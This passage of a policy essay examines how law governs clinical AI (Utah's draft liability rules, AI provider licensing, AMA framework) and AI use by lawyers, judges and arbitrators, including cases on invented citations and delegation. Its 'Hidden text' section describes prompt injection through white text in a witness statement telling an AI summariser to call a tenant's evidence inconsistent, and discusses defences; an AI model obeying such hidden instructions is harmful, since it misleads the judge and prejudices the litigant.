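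This puts less blame on the person nearest the accident, in line with the office's aim. Its *Policy Work* describes that aim as placing responsibility where someone made the real decision, "rather than on whoever is easiest to name". But the presumption may have unwelcome effects. A doctor is legally safer if the software shows her little, because the patient's lawyer could say she ignored a displayed confidence score or a link to the scan. The FDA's exemption, by contrast, encourages developers to show more. Hospitals may also counter the incentive to show less, since they would remain liable for choosing an opaque tool.

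The presumption also covers doctors who follow a wrong AI output, but not those who overrule a correct one. Mock jurors already judged the radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI most harshly, so the draft could add to the pressure on doctors to agree with AI.

The rules are stricter for systems that act before a clinician reviews their output. Anyone with the practical ability to deploy, configure, direct or disable such a system would count as a healthcare provider, and a patient could sue for malpractice and recover the full amount from any one of them. No sandbox agreement could waive this. Nonalgorithmic points out that this group could include a hospital that configures a system as well as the developer. Hospitals would then have a strong reason to keep requiring a doctor's approval, perhaps even where a system performs better alone.

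### Three hard cases

Suppose software reads a tired man's notes and suggests depression. The software is assistive as long as nothing happens until his GP decides, and she might well order blood tests instead. If the GP has only 15 seconds for each suggestion, her click is still an affirmative decision, but it isn't meaningful review, and a system that diagnoses without meaningful review is autonomous. On this reading, a clinic could change a tool from assistive to autonomous, and break the law, just by booking more patients. That seems right in principle, since the software is then effectively making the diagnosis. But it would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to examine the GP's schedule as well as the software.

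A renewal needs a new clinical decision, whereas an automatic refill only supplies what a doctor has already authorised, such as the next month of a year's prescription. In Doctronic's first phase, the system is close to assistive, because a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy gets it. In the second, the physician's review comes too late for the system to count as assistive. The system is then directive if it only applies an approved protocol, and the protocol for a blood pressure drug could be quite precise about doses and readings. But if a patient says she feels "a bit light-headed in the mornings", the software has to judge whether that is a side effect. The more the outcome depends on judgements like this, the closer the system is to autonomous. The third phase is closer still, since physicians would look at no more than 10% of the renewals. Directive and autonomous systems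 both need an agreement with the state, so for now the difference matters less than it might.

A billing code is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note that mentions a patient's slightly raised blood sugar and adds the code for type 2 diabetes. Drafting the note is assistive. Sending the code to the insurer could be fraud if the patient doesn't have diabetes, but it isn't obviously a clinical action, so Utah's classes may not cover it. Federal law also excludes billing software from the definition of a medical device. But if the code is copied into the patient's list of medical problems, the next doctor may treat him as diabetic, and the software will in effect have diagnosed him without anyone noticing. A sensible rule would let software choose codes for diagnoses a clinician has already made, but require a clinician's approval for any code that adds a diagnosis.

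### Licensing an AI provider

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, wants states to go much further. Its model law would license companies to provide care through AI, including systems that diagnose and prescribe without a person supervising each case. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September version.

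A company would first get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one if its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The state would have 90 days to decide on the provisional licence. If it did not decide in time, the company would receive the licence automatically on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what an AI provider could do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor, and no other licensing board could restrict reliance on these services.

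The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) defends the two-thirds rule as a way to base decisions on safety data rather than "professional turf wars". The worry is legitimate, because doctors fill most of the seats on medical boards and stand to lose work if software can renew prescriptions. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants also gained responsibilities gradually through supervised practice, as the institute wants AI to do. But the remedy replaces the boards' bias with one in favor of approval. On a nine-member board, four members could block a restriction that the other five thought necessary. And if an understaffed agency missed the deadline, a company could start treating patients before anyone had checked its evidence.

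The unsuccessful bill in the Iowa Legislature defines "advisory AI" as software whose user is "expected to review, contextualize, and determine whether and how to act" on a suggestion. Under that wording, the user could be a patient, and a tool could remain advisory even if nobody had time to do any of this, whereas Utah's draft requires the review to be possible.

The American Medical Association had warned against AI prescribing, but in October 2026 it published a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Under the framework, a system would gain clinical authority "through evidence" and keep it through demonstrated performance. A footnote defines "licensure" as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". The association would therefore approve a particular function, such as renewing blood pressure prescriptions, while the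 Cicero Institute would license the company as a provider.

They also disagree about who should be responsible for harm. In a brief on liability later that month, the association divided responsibility according to what each party knew and could have prevented. Developers would be responsible for an AI system's design, health systems for how they use it, and physicians only for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Under the Cicero model, the physician whom each company names as medical director isn't automatically liable for the AI's outputs, which is fair if she never sees them. But companies in a sandbox would also get a cap on damages for losses such as pain and suffering. A patient left in chronic pain by a wrong prescription could then receive less in damages from an AI company than from a doctor who had made the same mistake, unless the state capped doctors' damages too.

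## Legal guidance on assistance, advice and judging

Law has no agency like the FDA to test a language model before a solicitor or judge uses it, so the rules apply to the person using it, and they differ between the two jobs. A solicitor can advise a tenant that her landlord's offer is poor, but the tenant can ask someone else or take the offer anyway, and at a hearing the landlord's lawyer will attack any weak argument. A judge's decision takes effect without anyone checking the reasoning first, and the tenant can undo it only by appealing. Guidance for lawyers is therefore mostly about whether the finished work is sound, while guidance for judges also limits how they may reach a decision.

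### What lawyers have to check

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It is only advisory, because each state enforces its own rules, but most states base those rules on the ABA's. The committee applied duties that lawyers already had:

- competence, which means understanding roughly what a tool can do and checking its output
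- confidentiality, which requires the client's informed consent before her information goes into a tool that learns from what users enter
- communication, which includes consulting the client when the output will influence a significant decision, such as an estimate of her chance of winning
- honesty towards the court, which covers false citations
- supervision of staff who use AI
- reasonable fees, so that a lawyer who bills by the hour charges for the time she spent and not the time she saved

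How much a lawyer must check a tool's output to meet the duty of competence depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks for ideas may need to check less than one who is about to file a brief. The committee accepts that a lawyer using a tool to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has already compared its summaries with a smaller set and found them accurate.

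That is reasonable, but a small test can miss many errors. If 6% of the summaries were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no mistakes about 5% of the time ($0.94^{50}\approx 0.05$). So if she checks 50 summaries from a set of 1,000 contracts and finds no mistakes, she still can't confidently rule out 50 or 60 bad ones. That many errors may not matter if she wants to know the usual notice period, but they matter a lot if a single clause could stop a company sale.

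The fee rule also affects checking. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for checking, but on a fixed fee the time she spends on it reduces her profit. The committee adds that it may be unreasonable to keep charging the same fixed fee for work that AI has made much faster.

The committee also says that a lawyer can base her advice on a model's analysis but can't leave it to the model alone to advise the client or negotiate for her, however carefully its output is checked. A solicitor who asks a model whether the tenant should settle complies if she thinks about the answer and agrees with it, but not if she just pastes it into an email, even though the tenant might receive the same words either way. *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026), a Law Society of South Africa bulletin for lawyers, is stricter. It accepts AI for research and drafting but adds that AI "may never decide or reason".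 Taken literally, this is hard to comply with, because a draft of a legal argument contains reasoning.

In England, the Law Society and the Bar Council, which represent solicitors and barristers, publish guidance that permits generative AI and leaves the lawyer responsible for the result. The High Court set out the duty in *Ayinde*, the 2025 case about invented citations. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, just as they would check a trainee's work. The duty also covers research that someone else did with AI, so a solicitor who files fake cases supplied by a client is still responsible for them. The judges added that guidance alone wasn't enough, and that they expected the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to make sure lawyers follow it.

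Another approach is not to use the model for the tasks that most need checking. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The system needs the client's approval for each step and can't propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable. Barring the system from proposing case law eliminates the best-known kind of error. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a small-business owner may not know whether a letter of claim is any good.

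Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, describes US and British rulings that people lose legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret from the other side, when they upload privileged material to a public AI tool. A tenant who pastes her solicitor's advice into a free chatbot to have it explained might have to show that advice to her landlord.

Courts disagree about whether lawyers should disclose their use of AI. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, the Federal Court of Canada requires people to disclose AI-generated content in their filings, while the Illinois Supreme Court's policy is that courts shouldn't require disclosure. For lawyers, the Illinois position seems better, because a lawyer is responsible for every citation whether or not she used AI, and a disclosure doesn't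 show that she checked any of them.

### Judges in England and Wales

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, October 2025) is the current guidance for judges in England and Wales, and also covers clerks and other support staff. It lists three potentially useful tasks: summarising large bodies of text, suggesting topics for presentations, and administrative work such as emails, memos and meeting notes. It recommends against using AI for legal research to find new information that judges can't verify independently, although AI may help to remind them of cases they would recognise. It also recommends against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

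That reason is out of date, because GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months before this guidance, did much better than federal judges in Posner and Saran's car accident experiment. A judge who avoids AI analysis only because she has heard that it is unconvincing may start using it once she sees a convincing example. The Canadian Judicial Council has a rule that better models don't weaken, because it rests on authority. The council forbids judges to delegate decisions to assistants or computer programs "regardless of their capabilities", as quoted in a Quebec Superior Court ruling that Barry Sookman (2026) excerpts in translation.

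The most important sentence in the English guidance is probably "Judges must always read the underlying documents". It means a summary can't replace the file. The judge in the tenant's appeal has to read the neighbour's statement, and so could spot the date the landlord's notice arrived even if the summary leaves it out.

An AI summary can help a judge find her way around a long file or write the background section of her ruling. In a 2025 tax case, *VP Evans v HMRC*, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries as a first draft and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He hadn't used it for legal research. He decided the case, a procedural dispute, without a hearing. He didn't have to disclose his use of AI, since judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe their preparatory work.

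In October 2026 the judiciary supplemented its guidance for individual judges with a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written for the senior judges and officials who choose tools, run pilots and organise training. They are to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. This commits the courts to testing tools before judges depend on them. The statement doesn't settle whether using AI to draft a judge's reasons counts as support.

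### Hidden text

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also warns judges about "white text", which is text that a person can't see but a computer can read. Suppose the landlord's witness statement includes a line in white letters on a white background telling any AI tool to describe the tenant's evidence as inconsistent. The judge sees a blank space, but a language model receives the text without its colour and may follow the instruction when it writes the summary. Engineers call this prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore instructions inside documents, but the training isn't fully reliable.

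Reading the underlying documents partly protects the judge. She will see that the tenant's evidence is consistent, and may wonder why the summary differs. But even careful reading won't reveal the hidden line. The guidance treats white text as another reason for judges to take personal responsibility for their work, which is true but doesn't help anyone find the text. Printing the statement and scanning it again would remove white text, because the scanner can't detect it either, and a court office could automatically do something similar to every document it receives.

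This wouldn't catch an instruction that a party put in ordinary black type on page 240 of an appendix, relying on nobody reading that far.

### Quebec's guidelines

Quebec's courts went further on 4 September 2026, when their heads issued joint guidelines on AI. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that the guidelines apply from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal. Some months earlier, a newspaper had reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that didn't exist. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), judges may not use AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome or drafting any part of their reasons. They may use it to correct text they have written themselves and to produce a strictly descriptive summary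 of what people said and in what order.

| Task | England and Wales | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | Potentially useful, with checks | Only if purely descriptive |
| Correcting the judge's own text | Not listed | Allowed |
| Legal analysis | Not recommended | Forbidden |
| Weighing evidence | Not listed, but the judge must read it | Forbidden |
| Drafting reasons | Not listed, but the judge is responsible for them | Forbidden |

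Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make public rules usable, agrees with the substance of the guidelines but told Canadian Lawyer that they just list prohibitions and risks. He asks what a judge can act on. The guidelines advise judges to abstain whenever they are unsure. They also prohibit judges from giving an AI tool confidential material, their notes on a current case, or unverified documents from the parties, which may contain hidden instructions. They don't explain what verification involves.

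He has a point even about the permitted uses. A judge's draft ruling is normally confidential until she releases it, and none of the four courts has yet deployed a secure, authorised AI tool. A Quebec judge may therefore have no approved way to use AI to correct the grammar in her draft.

Descriptive summaries pose a different problem, because choosing what to leave out takes judgement. The rule works for a timeline of who testified about what, but not for a one-page summary of a three-day hearing. Shniger would prefer judges to use AI to find inconsistencies. For example, software could put a letter showing that the landlord's agent had no key beside his account of his November inspection. The judge could check both in a minute and would still decide whether the agent was lying. That seems safer than a summary, provided the judge doesn't assume the software has found every inconsistency.

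The courts' caution is still understandable, because guessing wrongly about what the guidelines permit could put a ruling at risk, while avoiding language models only loses a judge time. But a ban on nearly everything gives judges a reason not to disclose what they do use.

### US federal courts

In July 2025 two US federal judges had to withdraw faulty orders. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers then pointed out that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the results of several cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

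The judges explained what had happened only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked them. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's rules. In Wingate's, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that the documents had gone out before the usual review. Judges have always relied on their staff, and through them these two relied on AI without having decided to. A rule that covers only a judge's own use of chatbots would not have applied to either case.

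On 31 July 2025 a task force of the US federal judiciary issued interim guidance that allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI. It cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends particular care with new legal questions. Users should verify everything the tool produces and consider whether to disclose that they used it, and they remain accountable for the work. The guidance leaves individual courts to write their own policies, and state courts have theirs too. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that South Carolina bars judges and staff from drafting orders and opinions with generative AI "without direct human oversight and approval". With that oversight and approval, South Carolina judges can apparently use generative AI for this drafting, unlike judges in Quebec.

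Formal federal rules have made less progress. The best-known proposal, Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence. It would not govern how judges write their rulings. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's rulemaking has stalled over the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of the process and how to define AI, and that officials are close to shelving the main project. The objection about pace is fair, since a federal rule usually takes about three years and the models change every few months.

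In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) suggest that the judiciary run its own secure system for testing leading models. This would at least let judges learn where the models fail before they or their clerks use them on real cases.

### The school dispute in Johannesburg

The fullest judicial discussion of delegation so far comes from a family dispute in the High Court of South Africa, *FJL v TGO* (2026). A couple divorced in 2019, and the father agreed to pay for their two children's private schooling. In March 2025 he stopped paying the fees. That November, when he was about to fly business class to Europe to watch rugby, he asked the court to move the children to a cheaper state school, which would have taught them in Afrikaans, a language they had never had lessons in. An acting judge, a lawyer who sits as a judge temporarily, ordered that the children stay at their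 current school. In March 2026 the judge ruled that the order should apply while the father tried to appeal.

The father appealed against that second ruling. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers gave the court a list of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's citations (the table in the judgment has 12 entries). Some citations had the right case name but a reference that led to a different case. Others named a real case, but part of the quotation came from elsewhere. *Lubbe v Volkswagon*, which the acting judge cited in five paragraphs, didn't exist. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a librarian and a court researcher confirmed it. The acting judge had attributed some of the references to the mother's junior barrister, but she hadn't supplied them.

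On 31 July all three appeal judges upheld the order, and the children stayed at their school. Two declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that she thought AI was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe*, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She reasoned that asking him privately would have been improper and that he was entitled to answer through a proper process. She referred him to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers.

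Opperman then considered what it would mean if a judge had let AI decide. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. She argued that invented cases aren't law, because other people must be able to find the law and check it. A judgment also has to give the judge's own considered view, since having to give reasons helps prevent arbitrary decisions. If "the true decision maker was a machine", the father would not have had a hearing before a court. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that this part of her judgment doesn't bind later courts, because the result didn't depend on it.

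Opperman surveyed practice in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and found general acceptance of AI as an assistant for summaries, research, editing and drafting. She found no such acceptance of AI as a decision-maker or as a "verifier of last instance", meaning the final check on whether something is right. Even a judge who writes her own ruling makes software the final check if she has it confirm the citations and nobody reads the cases afterwards.

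She also had to decide what the errors meant for the parents. Four weeks earlier, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, India's Supreme Court had held that a decision is void "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material enters" the process. Opperman reconsidered the case herself, using real law, and reached the same result as the acting judge. For the children, this was clearly better than starting again in the middle of a school year. The Indian rule spares courts from having to work out how much a fake case influenced the judge, but it also punishes the winning party, who usually had nothing to do with the mistake.

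### An arbitration award in Quebec

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court did conclude that an arbitrator had delegated a decision to AI, and it annulled the award. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties choose instead of going to court. A Montreal care home had claimed about C$1.2 million from the health authority for places it said it had kept available. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, and the notice came almost three years after the authority had refused to pay. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

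The arbitrator's award relied on an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The health authority argued that the court couldn't infer the use of AI without expert evidence. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed, because civil cases require proof only on a balance of probabilities. In Barry Sookman's translated excerpts, Sheehan reasons that because these were the only authorities supporting the award, the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and abandoned his duty to review the result. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case in which a court has annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

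The inference is uncertain, because the arbitrator might have decided for himself that the notice was too late and then asked a model for cases to support his view. In that case the AI contributed only false support for a human decision. Sheehan's reasoning partly covers this possibility, because he also found that a party could reasonably think the arbitrator would have reconsidered if he had checked the cases. Sheehan cited an appeal court's earlier observation that people often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to write down reasons for it. On this view, an arbitrator who neither writes the reasons nor checks them has given up part of the decision, even if he chose the result himself.

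The arbitrator's result may well have been right. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract, though another arbitrator had decided the same question differently. He still annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Opperman could repair the acting judge's ruling because she was hearing an appeal, but a Quebec court can't reconsider the merits of an arbitration, so Sheehan could only uphold or annul the award. He acknowledged that an appeal might end differently, and that a minor use of AI, or a false reference on a minor point, might not justify annulment.

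His general account of AI is less convincing. He wrote that computer programs are too rigid for decisions that involve discretion because they follow programmed logic to a predetermined result. That describes the software of thirty years ago better than it describes a language model. Posner and Saran found that some models do apply rules more rigidly than judges, but nobody programmed those models to reach a particular result.

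### Detecting delegation without invented cases

In the Johannesburg and Quebec cases, people suspected AI use because some of the cited authorities didn't exist. As models improve and citation checkers become routine, that clue will disappear. An arbitrator could then paste the whole file into a model and sign the well-reasoned award it produces, with real citations and no evidence of delegation for the losing party to find. Known cases could therefore fall to zero even as delegation becomes more common.

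Other evidence is hard to get. Webber Wentzel explains that South African judges keep their deliberations confidential and account for decisions through published reasons, not by showing how they wrote them. Courts also presume that judges honour their oath of office unless strong evidence shows otherwise. Even with a list of errors that both sides accepted, Opperman could only call AI the most plausible explanation.

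Requiring judges to disclose their use of AI would help. The firm knows of no binding rule anywhere that does this, and New Zealand's guidance says judges needn't disclose it. But Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025 state that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made to a court document. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, Colombia's guidelines require similar disclosure, and the High Court of Kerala in India tells courts to record each use of AI and how a person verified the output.

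Disclosure matters more for judges than for lawyers. If a solicitor's argument is good, it makes little difference to the court who thought of it. But a litigant is entitled to the judge's own decision, and can't tell from a good ruling whether the judge made it. A dishonest judge could still hide her use of a model, but a false statement about it would itself be misconduct, and a log on the court's own system would make lying risky.

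### A clerk's first draft

Courts have long accepted that someone other than the judge may write the first draft. Law clerks, usually recent graduates, draft many US opinions. The lawyer who wins a motion often drafts the order too, which is risky. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in a divorce case because the order relied on cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

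Milo was the clerk in a leading South African case on assistance to arbitrators. In 1999 he assisted an arbitrator in a commercial dispute and wrote the first draft of the award, based on the arbitrator's views and directions. The arbitrator then restructured the draft and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of this from an itemised bill and claimed that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. It held that the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

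By that test, a judge could let a language model write the first draft if she had already read the file, reached her decision and told the model her reasons. Quebec's guidelines forbid this even though Sheehan's ruling accepts help from clerks and researchers. Treating clerks and models differently is defensible, because a clerk, like a trainee solicitor, can explain her draft and may warn the judge that the argument doesn't work.

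Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they or their clerks can't find honest reasons for the result they first had in mind. A language model can nearly always write such an opinion. If a judge wants to rule for a landlord on weak grounds, a clerk will probably struggle with the draft and come back to her, while the model will produce a fluent one. She could partly make up for losing that warning by asking the model for the best ruling in favour of each side, then working out for herself whether she can answer the one she rejects.

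Whether a judge decides before or after a ruling is drafted seems to matter more than who drafts it. A clerk who receives the file, picks the winner and gives the judge a finished ruling to sign has made the decision, even though no computer was involved. The Nevada unemployment tool follows the same order, drafting a ruling that a referee then signs.

### An AI arbitrator, by consent

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator also drafts the decision first, but with the parties' agreement. Milo reports that the association introduced it in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. The tool summarises both sides' submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. It then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises.

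Having the parties check the summaries is a good idea that courts could copy. A builder who has spent months arguing about a cracked foundation will notice if a summary leaves out his main point, and he has good reason to object. The check therefore corrects many omissions before the tool starts to reason about who should win. It works less well for a party who doesn't know which facts matter, such as a tenant without a lawyer.

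The human arbitrator's review is harder to assess. If he reads the submissions and is willing to reach a different result, he is exercising his own judgement, though the draft may influence it. If he has 15 minutes per award, he is probably only correcting the wording. This is less serious than it would be in court, because the parties have agreed to an AI draft. Sheehan annulled the Quebec award because the parties there had agreed to a human arbitrator and were entitled to the process they had agreed to.

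The agreement must be genuine, though. A landlord could require AI arbitration of disputes in every lease, and a tenant who needs somewhere to live by Friday would sign. Courts would have good reason to treat that lease differently from a contract between two companies, particularly when the tenant could lose her home.
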